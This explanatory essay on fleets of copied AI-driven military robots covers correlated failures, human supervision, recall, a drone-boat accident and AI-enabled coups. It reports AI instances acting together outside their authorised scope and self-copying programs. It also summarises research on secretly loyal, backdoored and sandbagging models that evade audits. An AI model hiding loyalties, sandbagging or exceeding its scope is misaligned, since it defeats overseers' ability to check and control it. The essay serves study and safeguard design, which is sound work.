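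In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014) describes their experiment as the first large-scale one of its kind. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities, working without contact with one another, each wrote a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random cases. The programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and later analysis traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of error, mainly in difficult geometry.

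Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the programmers. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed an initial test of 200 cases. On the million-case test, two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many programs made the same mistake. To check whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three. For a long, thin triangle, that circle can be far larger than the smallest one that contains the points.

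Majority voting still helped. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of that drop comes from one very bad program, whose 10,469 failures account for more than half of the single-program average. The other 47 programs averaged about 173. Voting protected well against the bad program, since no group of three failed more than 419 times, but it could not help when two of the three shared the geometry mistake. Diverse models should likewise protect an army well against one unusually poor supplier, but less well against a flaw in what every supplier learned from.

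Voting inside one weapon also requires it to run several models, which drains a small drone's battery. An army could more easily give each machine one model and use different models across the fleet. Suppose it divides 1,000 machines equally among five models, and each model has a 1 percent chance of a trigger that disables all its copies. If the triggers are independent, the chance of losing all 1,000 machines is one in ten billion, compared with 1 percent if they all ran the same model. But the chance of losing at least 200 rises from 1 percent to about 5 percent.

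That is an excellent trade for an army worried about losing its defences. It is less attractive if the failure means attacking civilians, because it is now five times as likely that some group of 200 machines will do so. The one-in-ten-billion figure also assumes that the models fail independently. If half of each model's 1 percent chance of failure comes from a blind spot common to all five, the chance that the whole fleet fails is at least one in 200.

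Five models also need five sets of tests. To be 95 percent confident that a model fails less than 1 percent of the time, a developer needs about 300 independent tests without a failure. For a rate of one in 10,000, it needs about 30,000. Five models would require about 150,000, and a developer who could run only 30,000 across all five would know much less about each one. A mixed fleet of poorly tested models could easily be worse than a well-tested uniform fleet.

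Uniformity also makes faults easier to find and fix. If a fault strikes a single machine about once in 10,000 missions, a fleet of 1,000 copies will on average run into it after ten missions each, while a fleet of 200 would take 50. Once people find the fault, one correction can serve every copy, provided they can get it to machines in the field. That is easier than correcting a bad habit in 1,000 human soldiers. But this works only for faults that show up in a few machines first. A shared trigger, a trick that an enemy has saved up, or a flaw that an insider planted may strike everywhere at once.

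Whether a fleet should be uniform or varied depends on what the machines do. Uniformity makes sense for robots that carry ammunition, since most of their failures are visible, fairly slow and harmless to bystanders. Variety is worth more in weapons that choose their own targets, but swapping one vision model for another trained on the same footage won't add much of it. Failures are more likely to happen at different times if the weapons combine thermal and ordinary cameras, if their models are trained on images from different sources, or if a person looks at the target itself instead of the computer's label for it.

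An army could also reduce the danger without a second model by limiting how many copies are active at once. If it sent out 200 of its 1,000 machines, a shared trigger could affect only those 200, and people might see the failure before sending the next group. The attack would be smaller, so commanders would lose some of the advantage in numbers that made copying attractive.

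## Can commanders stop, recall or correct thousands of copies?

Sending out machines in small groups only helps if somebody is watching them, and an army can't copy a supervisor's attention the way it copies a model. Suppose each machine needs a decision every 10 minutes, such as whether to attack a vehicle it has found, and a careful review takes 30 seconds. One supervisor can then serve 20 machines:

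machines per supervisor = time between decisions / time per review

An army with 1,000 machines needs 50 supervisors on duty, or 150 people in three shifts. This assumes that requests arrive evenly and nobody pauses. If requests arrive at random, they queue. When each review takes s seconds and the supervisor is busy for a fraction ρ of the time, the average wait before a review starts is:

wait = sρ / 2(1 − ρ)

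If each supervisor oversees 18 machines, the supervisor is busy 90 percent of the time and requests wait an average of 135 seconds. A truck at 50 kilometres an hour would travel almost two kilometres in that time. With ten machines per supervisor, the average wait falls to 15 seconds, but the army needs 100 supervisors. In a real attack, many machines would find targets at the same moment, so the queue would be longer.

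Faster reviews are the cheapest way out:

| Time per review | Machines per supervisor | Supervisors for 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 20 | 50 |
| 7 seconds | 85 | 12 |
| 5 seconds | 120 | 9 |
| 3 seconds | 200 | 5 |

At 3 seconds per decision, five people can handle the whole fleet, each making 1,200 decisions an hour. Suppose 2 percent of the machines' 6,000 hourly recommendations are wrong, or 120 an hour. Careful reviewers who catch nine in ten would let 12 through, while hurried reviewers who catch one in ten would let 108 through. Even with hurried reviewers, the army could still say that a person approved every attack.

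Those catch rates are invented, but 3 seconds is probably too short. ARI, an American advocacy group, says in a 2026 policy paper that people need at least about 3 seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that their understanding keeps improving until about 7 seconds. One of its two sources is a laboratory study of drivers, so the exact numbers may not apply to weapons. ARI wants Congress to require at least 5 seconds before an autonomous lethal attack, with waivers for commanders and exceptions for urgent defence. But it also says that human control becomes meaningless when the whole engagement lasts 10 seconds or less, as in the Patriot shootdown of the British Tornado. So 5 seconds is a bare minimum, as ARI more or less admits.

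### Do operators approve too readily?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found a great deal of it in two experiments, one with 135 participants and one with 423. Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then came back without its symbol, and participants had to say which it had been. A robot gave an opinion chosen at random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58 percent of the time in the smaller experiment and 67 percent in the larger. In those cases, their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 percent in the smaller experiment and from 65 to 41 percent in the larger.

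Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task was not much like real targeting. The participants weren't chosen for military expertise, and they couldn't check the robot's answer because the symbol had disappeared. They also tended to keep their first answer when they were confident in it.

Soldiers did better when the evidence stayed in front of them. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) asked 236 US Army cadets at West Point to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shapes of their wings and tails. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds before receiving advice from an AI or a human analyst. In the easier rounds, when the AI was wrong, they switched to its answer about 8 percent of the time, versus 18 percent for civilians of similar age and education. (The paper's lower figures of 3.9 and 9 percent also count trials where the AI was right.)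 These estimates adjust for the cadets' higher scores in practice rounds, but the civilians took the test three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI.

Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of not following correct advice, though some people may have trusted what they saw themselves. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes as a case where this mistake also killed people. In 1988 the ship's computer correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

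Experienced personnel may be even more suspicious. *Black Box Warfare*, a study whose abstract appears in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system and found that they were averse to its advice, especially when many civilians might die. Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) describes what appears to be the same research, which he conducted with two colleagues. Participants were more willing to approve strikes based on information from human officers than from the software, but the gap disappeared when they received more detail. Shereshevsky warns against relying too heavily on a single study.

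Real operations might differ from the study. The study itself, as quoted by a reader of Schneier's blog, mentions reports that Israeli operators approved suggestions from Lavender, an AI targeting system, in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept.

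Differences in people's motives and expertise may explain why the experiments disagree. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The bias was weak or absent among experts doing tasks from their own work, and stronger among online workers with little reason to care. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), people relied on automation more when rushed in some studies and less in others.

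These results are encouraging for an army that trains its supervisors well, but they are weak evidence about someone responsible for 200 machines. The cadets judged each aircraft themselves before they saw any advice, while a supervisor with 3 seconds per decision would probably see only the machine's proposal. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a related problem, the "triage trap", in which the software shows a commander one "best" target and filters out the alternatives, so the commander has nothing to compare it with. Training can't help a supervisor notice something the software doesn't show, such as a school.

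### When jamming cuts the link

A supervisor also needs a radio link to see what the machine has found and to send an order back. ARI considers jamming the strongest military argument for autonomy, because a remotely controlled machine can do nothing once it loses its signal. But jamming also prevents anyone from recalling an autonomous weapon. For example, a Ukrainian quadcopter that switches to attacking by itself when jamming cuts its link can't receive an order to stop.

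Even without jamming, stopping a large fleet is hard. If a stop order reaches 95 percent of 1,000 machines, 50 keep fighting. The commander can ask each machine to confirm that it has stopped, but one that doesn't reply could be destroyed, out of range or still attacking. The same order must also work on machines from different suppliers. Responsible Statecraft's *DoD promised a 'swarm' of attack drones. We're still waiting* reports that the Pentagon struggled to buy software that could command large numbers of different drones for its Replicator programme. The machines also need a way to reject fake orders, or an enemy could switch them all off.

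Designers have to decide in advance what a machine does when it loses contact with its commander. If it holds fire, an enemy with enough jammers can stop the whole fleet from attacking. If it carries on, the commander can no longer call off the attack. A compromise is a permission that expires, so that a machine may attack for, say, five minutes after the last valid signal. A shorter period gives the commander more control but makes jamming more effective.

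The best response to a lost link depends on the machine's job. A cargo robot can stop. An interceptor defending a city might reasonably keep firing if no passenger aircraft are near, since holding fire would let enemy drones through. A robot searching houses should hold fire, because people may surrender or civilians may appear after the link fails.

### Limits set before launch

Commanders can set some limits that work without a link:

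| Limit | Needs a link? | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Area | No | False navigation signals mislead the machine about its position, or civilians enter the area |
| Time | No | The period is too long, or a restart resets the clock |
| Target type | No | The model mistakes a tractor for a tank |
| Number of attacks | No | Every machine obeys its limit, but the fleet still makes too many attacks |
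| Self-disabling | No | The mechanism fails and leaves a live warhead on the ground |
| Approval of each attack | Yes | The link fails, or the supervisor approves without looking properly |
| Recall | Yes | The order comes too late or never arrives |
| Changes to targets or boundaries | Yes | Some machines receive the change and others don't |

A limit on target type is the weakest, since it relies on the same model whose mistakes it is supposed to contain. In a new theatre, distribution shift could make the model and the limit fail together. Limits on time and the number of attacks are sturdier because they need only a clock and a counter. They also let a commander calculate the worst case before launch:

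maximum attacks = machines launched × attacks allowed per machine

If a commander launches 200 drones with one warhead each, they can't make more than 200 attacks, whatever the software does. An area limit can keep those attacks away from a town. Self-disabling needs to be very reliable in a big fleet, because a 1 percent failure rate would leave ten of 1,000 drones live.

The disadvantage is that nobody can adapt these limits to events. Suppose an army launches drones at 11:50 with permission to attack for 30 minutes, and a ceasefire starts at noon. Without a link, the drones could keep attacking for 20 minutes after the ceasefire begins. A commander who expects a ceasefire can shorten the period, but she can't plan for a bus that breaks down inside the target area.

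If the limit is a setting in the same software that aims the weapon, an update or a mistaken command could remove it. A separate timer that physically disconnects the warhead is harder to bypass. But if every copy has the same timer, a defect in it could affect every copy at once, so engineers have to test the timer as carefully as the model.

### The drone boat at Channel Islands

An accident in California showed how one command can override a safety lock. Manson's *Project Maven* (2026), a book about the Pentagon's use of AI, gives the fullest account, in a passage reprinted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled until the boats were* (2026). In June 2025, the Replicator programme was testing uncrewed boats called GARCs at Channel Islands Harbor. Some ran software from L3Harris and others from Anduril, two American defence companies. Support boats were towing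 the GARCs out to sea with their engines in neutral and their autonomy off. Nobody was supposed to turn the autonomy on until the GARCs were well away from the harbour.

The autonomy software on one L3Harris-controlled boat came on during the tow. It was set to keep 80 metres from every other object, but the boat was still tied to the towboat. The drone boat sped up, slowed down and swung from side to side in front of the towboat, whose captain had no way to take control. The towboat capsized and threw him into the water. The drone boat then turned and came quickly towards him, for reasons that remain unclear. Another captain put his boat in between, and a third towboat pulled the man out without serious injury. The incident lasted about three minutes.

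Manson writes that a safety investigation found an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that disabled the lock against autonomous mode. L3Harris said the operator wasn't its employee. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes a Navy spokesperson who dated the accident to 23 June and blamed an "inadvertent command" that turned the engine on, but didn't say whether a person or a technical fault had sent it. Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters report, cites an anonymous source who blamed both human error and software failures. These explanations are compatible, since a well-designed system shouldn't let one accidental message start a boat under tow.

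The Navy halted the exercise and introduced new safety procedures. Engineers added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their mode prominently. The Pentagon also paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, but only after two other drone boats collided in July, so the June accident may not have been the reason.

The rule about keeping 80 metres away was sensible in open water but dangerous when the boat was on a tow rope. The person who could send commands was on the dock, and the person in danger could only watch. Only one boat misbehaved, and it was unarmed. If the same message had gone to 50 armed boats, the other crews might have had to escape from their own boats. The physical button is a good fix, but somebody may have to press it on every boat, so control takes more work as the fleet grows.

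### Sending a correction through the fleet

Suppose an army discovers on Monday that its 1,000 robots mistake tractors for artillery at dusk, and the developer needs until Friday to retrain and test the model. Until then, commanders have to withdraw the robots or restrict them to daylight.

On Friday evening, 600 robots are at bases with good connections and receive the new model within hours. Another 250 are near the front, where jamming blocks large downloads, so crews must bring them back or carry the file to them. The last 150 are in storage with flat batteries. A report that 60 percent of the fleet has the correction would be true but misleading, because the 250 robots most likely to fire still have the fault. Those in storage may be dangerous later, when somebody sends them out in an emergency with a model the rest of the fleet stopped using months ago.

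The army needs a version record for each robot that lists its model, ordinary code, maps, target lists and settings, along with the date of its last contact. A name like "version 4" isn't enough, because somebody could change the file without changing its name. Engineers therefore calculate a fingerprint, a short string of characters derived from the whole file, which changes if even one weight does. A separate chip should do the calculation when the robot starts, because altered software could report a false fingerprint.

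A signed update lets the robot check where a new file came from. The developer combines the file's fingerprint with a secret key to produce a signature. The robot holds a matching public key, which can verify signatures but can't create them, and it refuses any file whose signature fails this check. It should also refuse versions older than its own, or an enemy could reinstall a genuine old model with a known weakness. If the new model turns out to be worse, the developer can reissue the old weights under a higher version number.

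A valid signature proves who approved the file and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't prove that the file works properly. CrowdStrike's disastrous update, for example, came from CrowdStrike itself. Whoever holds the secret key can also change every robot at once, so requiring signatures from several people is safer. Expensive systems can lack such basic checks. Responsible Statecraft quotes a US Army memo about a communications system built by Anduril, Palantir and others, which warned that "we cannot verify that the software itself is secure".

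If a fault is too serious to wait for a correction, the army should withdraw the model from service. Robots with a good link can receive an order not to arm. For the others, crews may have to remove the ammunition or the gun. A permission to operate that expires every month would eventually disable a robot forgotten in a crate, provided its clock still works. All stored copies of the model also have to be deleted, because the developer, test ranges and allied armies may each have one and could install it again.

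### Copies that nobody ordered

In tests in 2026, many instances of one AI model acted together outside their authorised scope. Version records won't prevent this, since every instance could be running approved software. Commanders would also need to limit which machines can exchange messages and what each can do without permission.

When people install a model in robots, they can count the copies and stop making more, so a robot they miss is dangerous but remains one robot. If a program can copy itself, nobody may know how many copies exist, and any that survives can produce others, so stopping 99 percent of them might achieve little. Responders would have to secure every computer the program could reach, including civilian ones. Robots that refuse unsigned software would be hard for such a program to take over unless it obtained the signing key.

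### Checks before a machine goes back

A robot that survives one battle can be unfit for the next. Damage is the most obvious reason, but it can be hard to see. If a blast bends a gun camera by two degrees, the aim will be off by about seven metres at 200 metres. A technician should test the robot on targets at known positions, with the weapon unloaded, and repeat the test after fitting a new camera.

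The technician should also compare the software's fingerprint with the version record. If the robot has been in enemy hands, or out of sight for a few days, it is safer to replace suspect chips and reinstall everything from the master copy than to search for changes.

Stale data can be just as dangerous as incorrect weights. The map may show last month's front line or a hospital's old location, and the target list may include a type of vehicle that friendly troops have since captured. Testing the model's ability to recognise tanks would not detect these errors, so somebody has to check the dates of the maps and lists and replace any that are out of date.

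A model needs to be tested again for each new theatre. ARI reports that Maven, the Pentagon's AI system for analysing imagery, was trained mainly on images from the Middle East and Afghanistan. It did poorly when the Pentagon used it to monitor refugees in Ukraine, and developers had to add satellite images from there. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) warns that even a model trained on many landscapes may do badly in the tropics if it is tested only in Europe. Repeatedly adjusting the model to improve its European scores can make this worse, and the failures may be hard to detect. The tests should include local civilian vehicles as well as enemy ones.

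Copying reduces some of this work. The army can test a model once for a new theatre and apply the result to every robot with the same weights and sensors, but it has to inspect each robot's body separately. If an inspection takes 20 minutes, 1,000 robots need 333 hours of work, or about 42 eight-hour shifts. A commander who needs the robots back by morning will be tempted to skip the inspections, especially if the last hundred found nothing wrong.

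## Whom would an army of copies obey?

Signed updates and careful inspections help an army keep its robots obedient, but they don't settle whom the robots should obey. A president who had lost an election and meant to stay in office would also want a fleet that followed every order.

### Why rulers need their soldiers

No ruler can hold a country without people to drive the tanks, guard the prisons and fire on crowds, and any of those people can refuse, stall or report the plan. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet government detained President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, president of the Russian republic, defied them from its parliament building. The plotters planned to storm it, but officers in the elite units chosen for the attack would not go ahead, and some tank crews had already moved to protect the building. The coup collapsed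 on its third day.

Soldiers often do obey. Soviet troops shot peaceful demonstrators in Novocherkassk in 1962. The Moscow Times' *The Military's Role in Defeating the Coup* traces the later change in the troops' willingness to obey to the party leaders' attempt to blame the army for civilian deaths in places such as Tbilisi. In Myanmar, a group of defectors claimed in 2021 that about 1,500 military personnel and more than 1,000 police officers had left the new junta's forces. The Christian Science Monitor's *In Sudan and Myanmar, appeals to soldiers’ conscience* still called the army's collapse unlikely, because it had long kept its soldiers loyal with ideology, money and fear of punishment.

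Soldiers can also refuse quietly. New Lines Magazine's *How Disinformation Fueled the Tunisian Revolution* reports that soldiers typically looked away when crowds attacked police stations during the 2011 revolution. Many people believe the army also refused an order to fire on protesters, but the article says only that it would plausibly have done so if asked. Robin Campbell, in *In Practice*, a summary of research on the same revolution, describes how one defection can prompt others, so that a few frightened individuals may decide the outcome. Rulers therefore can't be sure beforehand that their troops will obey, which probably deters some from ordering a crackdown.

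### Three routes to a loyal machine army

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI forces could remove this check. They mean AI far more capable than today's, able to replace soldiers completely and outdo top experts at hacking, strategy and weapons design.

Copying turns many separate decisions into one. Suppose a coup needs ten commanders, and each has an 80 percent chance of going along. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten do is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. That figure is rough, because real officers watch one another and so don't decide independently. Ten units of robots running the same model would probably all obey the order or all refuse it, so the chance that all ten obey would be close to 80 percent. A plotter can also test the order on one robot in a laboratory, erase its memory if it refuses, and try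 a different wording. He can't do that with a colonel, who might report him to the police.

The first route is to make the machines openly loyal to one leader. The head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so requiring robots to obey him can sound reasonable. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army rushes to train its robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which takes priority, and the robots carry out some of his illegal orders. Today's weapons are simpler. A target-recognition model doesn't process information about who is president, and a drone's ordinary software accepts commands from anyone with the right codes. A leader could take over such a fleet by changing who holds the codes, without retraining anything.

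A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve one person or group against its stated chain of command. Forethought considers AI company executives the most likely people to plant one. An executive might replace his engineers with AI systems that obey him, then order those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would help build its successors and pass the loyalty on, until the loyalty reached models that the army buys and installs in thousands of robots. The army's checks might come too late, because the executive would have planted the loyalty years before anyone thought of building the weapon.

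The third route is exclusive access to powerful AI. A small group with much better AI than everyone else could hack the army's robots or secretly build its own force. Forethought estimates that a company could run millions or even billions of AI workers by 2030, if AI becomes as efficient as the human brain by then. These workers would replace human engineers who might otherwise talk to a journalist. Hacking seems the greater danger, because robots that run the same software have the same security holes. A secret army would need huge numbers of motors, magnets and batteries, and somebody would have to supply them. Forethought expects AI to automate the factories too, which is possible but makes the secret army the most speculative part of the argument.

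### Can auditors find a hidden loyalty?

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a loyalty to one politician in three sizes of an openly available language model. The models encouraged users with extreme views to commit acts such as sabotage if these would help the politician, and otherwise behaved normally. The loyalty appeared in about 70 percent of the conversations meant to trigger it, and in at most 2.5 percent of similar conversations without the trigger.

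The two researchers then tested the models as an outside auditor would, without access to their weights or training data. Five standard methods of questioning found nothing when the auditor didn't know which politician the models served, even if the auditor knew the trigger. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the best result for any method on any model was 17 percent.

Part of the explanation is that the loyalty was so narrow. An automated auditor that knew both the politician and the trigger elicited it in only 40 to 50 percent of its conversations with the three models. A loyalty that unreliable is hard to find, but it would also be a poor basis for a coup. Lamerton and Roger think an attacker with better training data could make it reliable.

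Checking the training data worked better. The researchers had another AI model rate 100 random conversations from each training set for signs of trouble. When an eighth of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the worst rating were poisoned. When about 3 percent was poisoned, one of the three worst-rated conversations was. These samples are tiny, but finding one poisoned conversation is enough to start an investigation.

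Data checks may miss subtler ways of instilling a loyalty. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) discusses experiments in which one model, told to be obsessed with cats, wrote sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers sometimes became fond of cats too, although the data never mentioned them. If a loyalty could be passed on the same way, an auditor could read every line of the data without finding it. The effect may depend on how the developer trains the second model, since the paper's title attributes it to LoRA, a method of retraining that adjusts a small set of added weights.

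*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test on 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, one of them a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. An AI auditor that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5 percent of its attempts, and in 58 percent with the best additional tool. On the hardest group of models, the average across all tools was 22.2 percent. These scores are generous, because the auditor had ten guesses and needed only one to be right. But the auditor was a fairly small model, and a stronger one might do better.

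False alarms are a problem too. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team with members from the UK AI Security Institute tried to identify which of five models were deliberately underperforming on tests. The auditors classified only one correctly and wrongly accused all three innocent models. When they could retrain the models, they got two right, still worse than tossing a coin. The test concerned hidden underperformance rather than disloyalty, but an army whose auditors did this badly might ground its loyal robots and deploy the disloyal ones.

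An army that wants weapons it can audit has a good reason to keep their models small, because small models are easier to check. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarises a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that stay dormant until a trigger appears. One might make a drone ignore any vehicle with a certain marking. The programme's quickest detection method, looking for statistical oddities in the weights, worked best on smaller models when clean ones were available for comparison. Backdoors in large language models remain an unsolved problem. Removing a backdoor completely is also unsolved, so a developer who finds one should go back to an older, clean model if there is one.

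These experiments show that people who control a model's training can hide a disposition from ordinary questioning. They offer much less evidence that an executive could do this without colleagues noticing, which Forethought itself says would be very difficult with a prominent AI system today.

### What still stands in a plotter's way

Armies may adopt such machines slowly, as the Pentagon did with Replicator, and a drone's pilot can refuse an order just as a tank driver can. But a plotter doesn't need the whole army, and Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way. Governments also take risks in wartime that they would reject in peace. Slow adoption will protect people only if governments use the time to build safeguards.

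Machines also depend on people to charge, arm and repair them. A small drone's battery lasts well under an hour, so ground crews going on strike could matter even in a three-day coup. A strike would matter less if the robots charged themselves, or if the plotter needed them for only one morning. To rule for years afterwards, he would still need mechanics and factory workers until AI could do their jobs too.

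Rival forces are a stronger obstacle, at least to a general. If the police, the army and a national guard have separate commanders, one force can stop another. Rival forces are less of an obstacle to a head of state who commands them all and can use whichever one obeys. Tunisia's president relied on the police and National Guard for repression and seldom called on the army. Rival forces would also do little to check one another if their robots all ran the same model.

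### Robots that refuse

A robot could also refuse orders more reliably than a human soldier, because it has no family to threaten and no use for a bribe. If one copy won't fire on peaceful demonstrators, the others probably won't either. Forethought notes that today's military AI doesn't refuse such orders, because it follows instructions and leaves legal compliance to its human operators.

Someone, or something, has to decide what is lawful, and that can be difficult during a coup. The Moscow plotters claimed that Gorbachev was too ill to govern and that his vice-president had taken over. Yeltsin declared their orders illegal. A robot told to obey the lawful president would have had to judge a medical claim and a constitutional dispute while receiving contradictory orders. A plotter could also have fed it false news reports.

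Forethought considers several ways to settle such cases and finds problems with all of them. If robots follow the intentions of the people who wrote their rules, those people gain enormous power. If the robots defer to a committee or a court, that body could stage the coup. If they interpret the text themselves, they may act on a loophole that no one noticed. Forethought recommends testing the rules on a vast number of strange cases, which would help but can't cover everything.

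A robot that judges its orders can judge them wrongly. An enemy might stage a scene that makes a lawful attack look like a massacre, and every copy might then stop fighting at the same moment. A robot that decided its commander was a criminal and shot him would be far worse. It seems much safer to build robots that can refuse orders to attack but never orders to stop. This rule keeps a robot's own judgement from starting any violence, though someone who wrongly orders a defensive force to stop can still get people killed.

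Forethought also suggests, more tentatively, a ban on using fully autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens. People would then have to put down any human insurrection, which would preserve the old check where it matters most. But a robot may not be able to apply this rule. Ukraine's robots fight inside Ukraine, so they can't tell from location alone whether a man with a rifle is a Russian soldier or a Ukrainian citizen.

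### Dividing control

Buying from several suppliers helps if no supplier's robots could carry out a coup alone and the other suppliers' robots could intervene. The suppliers also need to use independently developed AI. Two companies that adapt the same pre-trained model may both inherit its backdoor, and Forethought adds that one AI developer could corrupt every supplier that used its systems to design weapons.

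Divided command is the closest substitute for soldiers' consent. If each officer can direct at most 100 robots, a general who wants 10,000 must persuade 100 officers. Alternatively, an army could require several senior people to approve any order to a large group. Both arrangements slow an army down, and a surprise attack that killed the people with authority could paralyse it. A ruler could also fill the posts with reliable friends, though this gets harder as the number of posts grows.

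The same division has to apply to off-switches and to the keys that sign software updates, or one person could remove the 100 officers from the chain of command. Forethought recommends a human-controlled off-switch that doesn't rely on the robot's neural network. This switch would stop a robot with a secret loyalty, but a plotter who controlled it could also disable the robots guarding parliament.

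Audits should cover the training data and code as well as the finished model, since questioning alone did so badly in the experiments. The auditors shouldn't work for the developer or depend on its AI to do the checking. A rule that robots obey the law before any person is worth having even if it fails in a real constitutional dispute, because many illegal orders are not close calls. (Whether the person who gives such an order can be punished is a separate matter.)

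A determined leader might remove all of these safeguards. Forethought answers that many people would try to seize power only if they had an easy chance, and that some safeguards, such as terms in a supplier's contract, are hard for one side to cancel. That is plausible for a cautious president in peacetime, but much less so for one with emergency powers in wartime. Governments should therefore divide control of the robots before buying them.

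## Does mass replication make war more likely or harder to contain?

Dividing control of a robot army may protect a country from its own leaders, but it won't reassure neighboring countries, which still face a large fleet that can attack at short notice. Such fleets could make war more likely or harder to contain in four ways. Leaders may go to war more readily if only machines are at risk. Large stocks may give an advantage to whoever strikes first. Automated forces may react to each other too fast for people to intervene. Armies that can replace their losses may fight for longer.

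### Fewer people at risk

*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) cites studies in which American presidents, security officials and the public were all more willing to use drones than crewed aircraft. This supports the first mechanism, though sending a drone is a much smaller step than starting a war. The paper focuses more on what happens after the other side shoots the drone down.

He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams of American planners. In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia had shot down a US reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of an American ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died. Everything else was the same, and each team had 30 minutes to agree on a response.

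None of the four drone teams recommended a military strike, but all three other teams did. The drone teams preferred measures such as diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions and fighter escorts for later flights. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one team concluded. Two of the teams that had lost a crew also wanted to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

There were only seven games, but every team in the crewed group recommended strikes and no other team did. If the type of aircraft made no difference, the chance of all three teams that recommended strikes being in the crewed group would be 1 in 35. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US officers, who on average chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued, so deaths don't explain the whole difference.

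Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019) asks whether Chinese or Russian officers would react the same way. Russia's behaviour in 2015 suggests they might. Turkey shot down a Russian drone that October, and Russia publicly ignored it. After Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

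Iran shot down a US Navy RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, on 20 June 2019. The World's *ladder theory part i* (2022) attributes the absence of a wider war to the aircraft being a drone, and President Donald Trump stressed that nobody had been on board. The case also helps address a weakness in the wargames, where the teams might have been reacting partly to price, since a Predator cost about $4 million and an MC-12 $17 million. The Global Hawk cost $130 million, and the United States still limited itself to a cyberattack. But Trump wrote the next day that he had stopped air strikes ten minutes before they were due, after hearing that about 150 people might die.

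Milder retaliation doesn't settle whether drones make war more likely overall, because it changes only one of two numbers:

expected escalations = number of incidents × chance that each one escalates

Drones probably increase the number of incidents. Leaders send them on more missions, and Lin-Greenberg found in another wargame that rivals can be more willing to shoot them down when they expect a mild response. As an invented example, suppose a country loses one crewed aircraft a year, and that loss has a 20 percent chance of escalating. If it instead loses ten drones a year, each with a 5 percent chance, the chance that at least one loss escalates is about 40 percent. With only two drone losses, it is about 10 percent. Frequent drone losses could therefore raise the overall risk even if each one is less likely to escalate. Lin-Greenberg expects drones to make conflicts more frequent but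 generally less intense, according to *The Remote Revolution*, Boston University's account of a talk he gave.

### From one lost drone to thousands

The wargames were about a single aircraft. Lin-Greenberg thinks repeated attacks could provoke a stronger response if they seriously reduced what a military could do, and that states with small fleets might reach this point sooner. A country that lost 2,000 of its 3,000 border drones overnight might conclude that an invasion was coming, even though nobody had died.

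In September 2025, about twenty Russian drones entered Polish airspace, and NATO aircraft shot some of them down. Poland called for consultations with its allies, but the incident didn't lead to fighting between Russia and NATO. That is mildly encouraging, but nobody died, and a copied fleet could include far more drones.

The restraint that countries show when they lose machines also doesn't extend to the people those machines attack. In January 2024, an Iranian-backed militia's drone killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan, and the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria a few days later. Armies want fleets of thousands mainly for attacking, so how the people under attack react will often matter more than how calmly the owner takes its losses.

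Sending machines may also show less commitment than sending soldiers. Military Times reports that in Lin-Greenberg's research, some teams that could send either a crewed or an uncrewed bomber chose the crewed one because it showed "skin in the game", and many asked for both. By the same reasoning, a border guarded only by robots might deter an invader less than one guarded by a few hundred allied soldiers, whose deaths could bring their country into the war.

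### Does a large stock reward striking first?

The economist Thomas Schelling described how two countries that both prefer peace could still end up at war, because each fears a surprise attack and knows that the other does too. The temptation to strike first is greatest when an attack destroys weapons faster than it uses them up. For drones attacking other drones, a rough test is:

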